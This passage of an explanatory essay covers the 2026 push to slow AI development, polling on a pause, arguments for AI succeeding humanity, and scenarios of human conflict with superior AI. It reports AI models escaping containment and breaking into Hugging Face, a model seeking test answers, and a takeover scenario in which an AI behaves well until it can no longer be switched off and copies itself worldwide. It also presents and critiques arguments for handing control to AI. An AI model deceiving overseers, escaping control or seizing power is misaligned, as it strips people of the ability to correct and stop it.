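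Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for an AI slowdown within hours. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI research.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face incident made him fear that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He does not mention the protesters, which is some evidence that they did not change his mind, although an executive might not admit to giving in to a hunger strike.

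The campaigners had at least proposed ideas that the companies later took up. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, which is close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted from Hassabis. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal in September. Nobody can tell whether the executives would have had the same ideas without the campaign.

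### What the companies have done

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised never to hold the technology back, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

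The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire auditors and form their safety teams by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every date without delaying a model.

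OpenAI held back a model called Astra 6.1 on 28 September, the day before the signing, because it had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Altman has also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), but neither step stops OpenAI from training its next model.

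Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei also proposes a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he calls the company's own measures experiments rather than permanent commitments and admits that self-regulation is not enough.

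Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic also released products as usual, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading in November. The blog accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic told investors so in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the six-week delay is only about an eighth of a year, and Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two.

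### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The companies could not end these restrictions when it suited them. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

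The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill that MeriTalk quotes sets a lower bar by including AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that some existing models do that.

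The Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Casar was still promoting it on 30 November as an alternative to Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

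Sanders's office also pointed out that major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but AI safety experts argue in Common Dreams that even the law Amodei proposes would not stop the most dangerous advances.

| Measure | Binding? | Slowing by early December 2026 |
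|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Yes | None required |
| White House accord | No | None required |
| OpenAI's hold on Astra 6.1 | No | One release delayed |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | At least six weeks for one model |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to build the next | No | 14 days for each frontier model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Only if it passes | None |

The campaign has made much progress since 2023, when no laboratory would pause at all, but every slowdown so far has been voluntary and brief.

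### What the polls asked

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. How many want it to stop depends on the question.

Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. It asked whether AI development should pause, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue, to gain significant benefits. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% chose the pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause across the six countries polled ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

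CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it completely. This conflicts less with Politico's poll than it seems to, because Politico offered nothing between pausing and continuing, so people who wanted slower progress had to pick one or the other. A pause also sounds more temporary than a complete stop.

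Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, gave respondents four options. Among them, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. Even the 30% chose a conditional stop, so none of these results shows majority support for a permanent ban like the one in Sanders's bill.

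Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Headlines reported the combined 73%, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully say they were somewhat concerned. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

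Politico and CBS polled people within ten days of Coxon's resignation, when warnings about AI were all over the news, so some of the alarm they found may fade. General pessimism about AI seems more stable. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

People who are worried about AI don't necessarily act. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll, quotes a truck driver who expects to lose his job to self-driving trucks and sees nothing he can do about it. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people offered to sign than signed.

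### Is advanced AI inevitable?

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, published a sophisticated defence of the truck driver's view in a 2025 essay called *The future of AI is already written*. The essay compares humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

Mechanize argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them, because each one becomes possible only once others exist. Inventors working separately therefore often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone. Civilisations in Europe and the Americas each developed farming, cities and states, though they had no contact for thousands of years. Mechanize concludes that somebody will automate the economy whatever anyone else decides, since a society that refuses a very useful technology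 will fall behind those that adopt it.

The examples prove that stopping one inventor rarely matters, since people would still have had telephones if Bell had given up. But nobody tried to stop the telephone itself, so the examples don't prove that stopping everyone would make no difference. Some technologies also arrived on different continents thousands of years apart, which slightly supports the campaigners, who would welcome a delay that long. Like a list of wars that leaves out the countries that yielded, the list includes only technologies that people built, so it can't show how many they could have built but didn't.

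Campaigners cite other technologies whose use has been limited. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them.

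Human cloning and gene editing show that countries can leave a technology alone for decades without a world government. But countries had little temptation to cheat, because a cloned baby brings no wealth or military power. Biological weapons did offer military power, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme to develop them after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI because they give their owners power. Their history suggests that determined governments can slow the spread of such a technology, but it is no precedent for preventing its invention, since the United States built the bomb as soon as it could.

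The best reply to Mechanize relies more on how few organisations can build the most advanced AI than on history. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are well ahead of everyone else. Their models need huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Governments could restrict the supply of these machines and chips far more easily than they could police every programmer.

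This advantage may not last. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects developers to need less computing power over time to build dangerous models, so a limit that works today would have to get stricter every year. Chips already in data centres would also keep working. Chip controls are therefore a good way to gain time, but by themselves they would enforce a permanent ban poorly.

Competition is also less of an obstacle if the competitors are afraid of the same thing. Suppose two companies each value a world where both slow down at 3, one where both race at 1, and slowing while the other races at 0. Let q be the chance that the other company slows. If racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 2, because it is dangerous for everyone, slowing is worth 3q and racing is worth

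2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Slowing is then better whenever q is above one half, so each company mainly needs to trust the other. If racing ahead is worth 4 instead, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q for slowing. Trust no longer helps, and slowing is better only if the penalty for breaking the agreement is greater than 1.

Amodei's plan addresses both possibilities. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices could reassure rivals that it is keeping its promises, and the law he wants could punish companies that break theirs. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei's own company is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, which encourages other companies to race as well.

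Governments have been less willing than companies to accept the slowdown. Trump rejected it, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei praises. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but it suggests that rivals can cooperate on AI to some extent.

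### What slowing down would cost

Amodei's most personal argument against a halt concerns medicine. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any long pause would delay those cures, and some people who could have been saved would die.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that a pause delays this by a year at a cost of 30 million lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

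30 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.36 percentage points

Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% should expect a one-year pause to meet that target easily, provided that people use the year well. If they learn nothing about safety, the pause leads to 30 million deaths and saves nobody. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter is essentially that it would have led to this kind of wasted pause. The number of deaths might also be smaller, because companies could keep using existing models for medical research while they stopped building more powerful ones.

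Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first if democracies stopped. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of it.

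That question is a good objection, mainly to racing for a decisive lead. A country that only wants to avoid being helpless has a stronger case for keeping up. The public is also divided. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind for the sake of safer AI. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that almost half of Trump's voters want the United States to stay ahead even if that means taking risks.

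A slowdown could also concentrate power. Strict rules might protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt smaller firms to avoid this, covering only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A government that can inspect data centres and dissolve companies might abuse that authority. This problem is harder to solve, but racing could concentrate power too, since a company that reached superintelligence first could end up with more power than any regulator.

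### Protest, disruption and violence

Campaigners disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI, an international protest group, keeps to lawful demonstrations and lobbying. Members of Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, arguing that the danger to everyone's lives justifies breaking a minor law. A blockade gets more attention than a letter, and protesters who accept arrest show that they are serious. But blockades inconvenience people who have no say over what the company builds, and may put off some of the majority who already want slower development.

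Both groups reject violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and seemed to be giving up on non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in the city. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

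Campaigners who oppose violence argue that it is wrong and would also fail. A company can replace a frightened or injured executive, and its competitors would carry on in the meantime. An attack also gives politicians a reason to treat every critic of AI as a threat, much as the shooting of a hosier in 1812 helped the opponents of the knitters' bill. The campaign's main asset is that most people already support some of its aims, and it would be foolish to risk that support for an attack that could not stop AI.

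## The case for letting AI succeed humanity

A few AI researchers and writers reject the assumption, made by campaigners against superintelligence, that humanity ought to win. Unlike Plenty Coups, who adapted to a defeat he never welcomed, they would welcome humanity's defeat. They support succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of civilisation, and think that preventing it could be a mistake even if people could do so.

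Advocates of AI succession give yielding a higher value than winning in the break-even formula. Then even certain victory would not justify fighting, unless fighting had value in itself or helped someone else.

People use the word "succession" for three quite different proposals:

| Proposal | People alive now | Later generations of humans | Who makes the big decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with AI as heir | Die, perhaps early | None | AI |
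| Voluntary replacement | Live out their lives or choose to become machines | Fewer each time, until none remain | Humans at first, then AI |
| Handover of power | Live on | Live on | AI |

An argument for one of these may not support the others. For example, someone who would let a wise machine set interest rates may not want it to take over the planet from their grandchildren.

### Mind children and worthy successors

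The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known image of AI succeeding humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that people pass on more and more through culture rather than genes, and that intelligent machines would be the children of our minds. The machines would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought very little would have to be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us.

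Moravec also imagined how a person might join them. A robot surgeon scans the brain of a conscious patient layer by layer, simulates each layer on a computer, and removes the original tissue once the patient can't tell the difference. By the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he expected biological humans to have a comfortable retirement first, paid for by taxes on robot-run companies. His two books contain elements of all three proposals.

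In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said people should prepare for succession instead of fearing it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the rise of designed minds as a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He said people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He added that any change should be voluntary.

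Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market-research firm, sets a higher standard. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of life. Faggella doubts that the companies' current race will produce such a being, and he wants international governance to prevent a reckless one. He and the campaigners could support the same treaty for now, although they hope for very different things afterwards.

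### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands control to it. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that on 3 August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the full tweet, which adds that "unfortunately" this was increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader.

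Torres collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post much the same way. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post more mildly, as a new version of the old warning from someone who still worries about AI safety.

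Musk named a good outcome for a bootloader without saying what should happen to the people. The metaphor doesn't settle this either, since a bootloader normally stays on the computer after the main system has started. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report in which Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors", much as Butler expected in 1863. Humans would survive in that future, but Musk may have been predicting it without approving of it. Still, the missing "unfortunately" suggests that he has become more comfortable with the idea.

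### Plan A and the case for a handover

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a clearer example of a handover. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a "positive vision" of how humanity can avoid catastrophe and flourish, and as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

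80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan in which development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform the best human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. If researchers still can't align anything more powerful, the pause can continue indefinitely.

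Under this proposal, people hand over most of the big decisions to AIs only after superintelligence arrives. They keep their lives and property, and receive shares in the resources of space. This is very different from yielding to an AI takeover. On this view, losing control in a race would be a disaster, and people should give up control only when they have good reason to trust the AIs and could still refuse.

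Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that a handover is worth aiming for in its own right. Evolution did not select people for virtue, but developers can try to build it into AI. AIs could also understand hard problems better than people do and make decisions faster. The blogger would already prefer the decisions of Anthropic's AI model Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

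Before AIs succeed humanity, they must show strong evidence that they are not scheming, reason well about ethics, revise their values for good reasons, and have stable preferences. They must also be far more intelligent than people and have handled smaller responsibilities well, such as running a company. These conditions rule out current systems. Pleasant conversation is weak evidence of virtue, since according to 80,000 Hours, the model that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a test.

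The blogger Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world that muddles along as usual would have less than 10% of that. If the best world scores 100, the one that muddles along scores less than 1. Suppose handing control to AI had only a 2% chance of producing the best world and otherwise produced nothing of value. Its expected score would still be 2, which is higher than the score for keeping control and muddling along.

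But a failed handover could be much worse than nothing. If it filled space with suffering and scored −100, people would need more than a 50% chance of success to justify the attempt. The conclusion also depends on a scale on which nearly everything people now hope for counts for less than 1%, and most people have no reason to accept that scale.

### The argument for replacement

Unlike a handover, replacement leaves no humans to benefit from it in the end. The argument for it has to be stronger, and combines ideas from Moravec, Sutton and Faggella:

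1. What makes a life valuable is what the being experiences, understands and does, whatever its species.
2. Future AIs could have far more of these things than humans do.
3. Children replace their parents in every generation, and this wrongs nobody.
4. So AI could replace humanity without wronging anyone, and the world would be better for it.

The first premise is hard to reject entirely, since torturing a kind and thoughtful alien would be wrong even though it wasn't human. But if species makes no difference to a being's right to live, humans have that right too. An AI that would enjoy the world more than we do may not kill us to get it, just as a neighbour who would enjoy your house more than you do may not kill you for it.

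### Whether AI would have experiences

The second premise is doubtful if AIs aren't conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation with marvellous technology and nobody to benefit from it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". On most views of value, replacing humanity with such a civilisation would be a total loss, however clever the machines were.

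Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Under some theories, it depends on how a system processes information, in which case a computer could have it, while under others it depends on a living body or the physical structure of a brain. Asking an AI doesn't help much, because developers train it on what people have written about their feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly without having felt any.

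Supporters of succession might say they don't need to be certain that AIs would be conscious. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if its members were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. Replacement would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of consciousness was above 10%. However, anyone can win this kind of argument by choosing a bigger multiplier.

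People could also wait and try to find out. If the AI civilisation might last a billion years, spending a century on the question would take only a ten-millionth of that time, so anyone who cares mainly about the distant future should be very patient. Bentham's Bulldog worries that acting now to prevent a handover makes one less likely ever to happen. That is a reason to avoid permanent bans, but it doesn't justify hurrying.

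### Whether AI would keep what people value

In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered what else might be missing if AI replaced humanity. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics, because that would help it make more. But it might have no use for music, which may be an accident of how human brains work. AIs might also merge into a single mind, with nobody else to love or argue with.

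Moravec's promise that the machines could remember us doesn't resolve this worry, because an AI could store every symphony ever written without caring about any of them. Faggella would accept the loss of music if something equally valuable replaced it. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it would mislead people by comforting them with the thought that their culture will live on.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will eventually change beyond recognition anyway. This is probably true, but a medieval monk who would dislike much about modern life would still recognise friendship, grief and jokes. People can also argue about changes as they happen and reverse some of them. If AI with the wrong values replaced humanity, there might be nobody left who wanted to reverse that change.

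### Whether AI would be like a child

Parents raise their children for years, and their children rarely cause their deaths. A son who kills his parents for their house is a murderer, even if he then lives a better life there than they did. The comparison with children therefore doesn't justify an AI taking power by force. It also leaves out the billions of human children and young people already alive, whose place the "mind children" would take.

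The comparison works much better when the replacement is voluntary. Suppose that over several centuries people freely chose to have fewer children, or to move their minds into machines, until no biological humans were left. The philosopher Jan Narveson sees nothing wrong with everybody choosing not to have children. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to reproduce would be the greatest conceivable crime, because so much happiness would be lost. But happy AIs could make up for that loss, so even Sidgwick's reason for objecting might no longer apply.

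People might not be free to refuse, however. If employers hired only people with machine minds, and governments stopped listening to everyone else, the last biological humans might give in because they had no other way to live. That would be closer to gradual disempowerment than to a free choice. Calling the process voluntary would be more convincing if those who refused kept an income, legal rights and enough political power to protect both.

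### Who could consent for everyone

Patients can consent to Moravec's operation for themselves, but nobody can accept extinction on everyone else's behalf. Even if 99% of people voted to die, they would have no right to kill the remaining 1%, more than 80 million people.

A handover is less extreme, because people constantly let others make decisions for them. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to electing representatives. But voters can remove a government at the next election, and they might have no way to remove a superintelligence. An AI that people could dismiss would be more like a civil servant. If they can't dismiss it, their consent to the handover also binds those who voted against it and everyone born later.

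The blogger also suggests giving AIs political rights and letting them gradually outnumber human voters. If the AIs were conscious, this would extend a familiar liberal principle to new kinds of beings. But an AI can be copied in seconds, so whoever owned the most computers could win every election. Any such system would need to limit copying or use a rule other than one vote per mind.

Dario Amodei rejects AI government altogether, in a statement that Zvi quotes in full. He points out that defenders of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he says, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and the same applies to rule by AI. Bentham's Bulldog responds to this kind of objection by arguing that human control could exclude far greater numbers of future digital minds. But those minds do not exist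 yet, so human control does not take a vote away from them. The blogger also proposes a compromise that would be easier to accept, in which humans keep control of the resources near Earth.

Zvi also doubts that anyone has a workable alternative. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, companies that promise to build it and keep humans in charge are asking people to consent to something the companies can't deliver.

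Some supporters of an AI future expect the public to change its mind. Torres reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, hinted at this in an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, who flatly disagreed. People do sometimes come to like what they once opposed, but predicting that they will doesn't give anyone permission to act now, particularly if acting would leave them unable to object.

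### Williams and the superior aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could take humanity's side without first proving that humans are better than other beings. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, is a reply to philosophers who compare favouring humans to racism. Williams argued that the two differ because racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about other races, such as that they are less intelligent, while people everywhere understand "It's a human being" as a reason without any such claim. He added that humans can matter to each other even if they don't matter to the universe.

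Williams then imagined the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They study us carefully and conclude that our faults are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Someone committed to impartial ethics might have to agree. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

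Peter Singer, one of the philosophers Williams was criticising, replied that people often ask this question to silence doubts about whether their own side is right. A nationalist can ask it too. Singer thinks we should ask what would be best for all those affected, even if the answer goes against us. Williams could say that the nationalist's loyalty is harmful and humanity's is not, but he would then be judging loyalties by a standard other than loyalty, as Singer wants.

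Ordinary morality suggests a position between them. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to get an organ for their own. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be replaced, but not torturing conscious AIs for fun. This explains why people may resist Williams's aliens without showing that the aliens have miscalculated.

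The choice is also easier with AI than with the aliens, because the aliens already exist and have interests of their own, while an AI successor that nobody builds can't be wronged. Some utilitarians think failing to create happy beings is as bad as taking happiness away from existing ones, but few people believe this about the children they could have had.

### Alexander's fleet and Torres's labels

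In his essay, Alexander reaches a conclusion close to Williams's on this point. He grants that AIs might be conscious individuals who love art and philosophy, and that a future full of them could be valuable. He then imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. Even if the aliens had all these qualities, he would want humanity to fight back.

Alexander's aliens are about to kill people who have done them no harm, and those people have a right to resist murder even if resisting won't deter future attackers. That is a reply to the possible objection that the instinct to fight invaders evolved through repeated conflicts, in which a reputation for fighting back protects people later. Nobody would be left to benefit from that reputation after losing to a single, final invader.

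All this makes it surprising that Torres calls Alexander a "pro-extinctionist". Torres cites an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which Alexander contrasts giving scientists time to solve alignment with permanently banning smarter-than-human AI, which he says would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The passage supports Torres's claim that Alexander rejects such a ban, but he doesn't say there that humans should die out. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander asks what it would take to "honestly tell our children that we rose to the occasion", so he evidently expects humanity to continue.

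Torres seems to use "extinction" broadly enough to include a future in which people choose to become digital beings. Biological humanity might disappear that way, and Torres is entitled to object to it. But most readers will take a pro-extinctionist to be someone who wants people to die. The label is especially confusing for Yudkowsky, whom Torres puts in the same group, because he has spent decades trying to prevent AI from killing everyone.

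Torres describes Plan A more accurately, because it does end with people handing power to AI. Torres objects that a tiny group would decide everyone's future. Plan A partly answers this objection by making research public and spreading AI across many countries, but no one in the scenario can consent on behalf of readers who dislike the ending.

### "It would be good" and "it cannot be stopped"

Sutton defends succession partly by arguing that it will happen anyway. He told Patel that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. Even if every step is correct, it doesn't follow that the result will be good. Everyone now alive will probably die some day, but few people see that as a reason to welcome death.

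Even if a worthy successor would be wonderful, that wouldn't make it inevitable either, because people could fail to build one or decide not to. Faggella's worry about the current race makes sense only if a good succession is not guaranteed.

It is possible to predict that AI will succeed humanity without celebrating it, as the programmer George Hotz does in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He expects machines or some hybrid to succeed humanity in the long run because they are better suited to space. But he denies that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, since even a superintelligence would have to wait for parts to arrive and for factories to make chips. If he is right, Sutton's last step may take much longer than the others.

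The arrival of superintelligence is also separate from succession. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A says that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. The plan assumes people could still choose when to build it and whether to give it power.

Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is inevitable. People can volunteer for something only if they can refuse it, so supporters of succession would have to persuade them that it would be good. If people can't refuse, their agreement doesn't show that succession is good, because people often think better of an outcome once they believe they are stuck with it.

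## What a conflict with a superior AI would be like

People can resist an AI only if they notice that it is gaining power and still have some way to stop it. The Melians knew who was attacking them and what the attackers wanted. An AI might never make a demand that people could refuse, and the conflict might have no clear beginning.

### Takeover, war and gradual disempowerment

In a sudden takeover, an AI with goals that conflict with people's goals would behave well while they could still switch it off, then act against them once it expected to win. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and lethal drones among the means it might use. It might first copy itself onto computers around the world, so that no single company could shut it down.

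Resistance to a takeover would mostly have to come early, from people who secure computers, test models and watch for odd behaviour. Once the AI had spread, governments might have to shut down the global internet, a possibility that Salib and Goldstein take from a RAND report. A shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and food supplies, so officials would probably hesitate if the evidence was ambiguous. But like Butler's machines, the AI would depend on people for as long as they ran the power stations and chip factories, which would give it a reason to wait or to keep some people alive.

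A war between rough equals would be more familiar. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) describes how AI systems might become able to fight one. They could start by going on strike at the companies that use their labour, then pool their money, and eventually form police forces to protect themselves. They could also fight a civil war inside a weak state. People could resist with armies and allies, and by cutting off chips and electricity. Both sides would have reason to negotiate, because each could badly hurt the other. But if AI kept improving, the two sides might not stay equal for long.

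*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without being attacked. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Companies need people as workers and as customers who spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't, and countries will face similar pressure from their rivals. People could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

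The usual forms of resistance would then stop working. Strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers with software, and boycotts achieve little when people have hardly any money to spend. Automated police might predict and prevent uprisings. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

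Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Its example is a reason to secure people's rights before AI does most of the work, though an imperfect one, since Norwegians still work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume continuous technological progress, which an alarmed public might interrupt.

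Resistance to gradual disempowerment would be political. People could tax AI revenue, require human decisions in courts and armies, and limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since whoever breaks them gains an advantage. Accepting defeat would mean carrying on as usual, because there would be nobody to surrender to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that no single agent or event causes this kind of loss.

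### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there will be an adversary. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt, because organisations need years to rearrange their work around a new tool.

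Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI can do only what its access to the world allows, and engineers have long limited unreliable systems by restricting their permissions, monitoring them and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. On this view, people have no more reason to surrender to AI than to electricity, and the real disputes are about the terms of its use, as they were for many Luddites.

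The events of 2026 cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. The models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped OpenAI's containment. Salib and Goldstein point to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. An AI could use the same skill to defeat the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Amodei's report that AI has begun to speed up its own development also matters, because an AI laboratory can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can.

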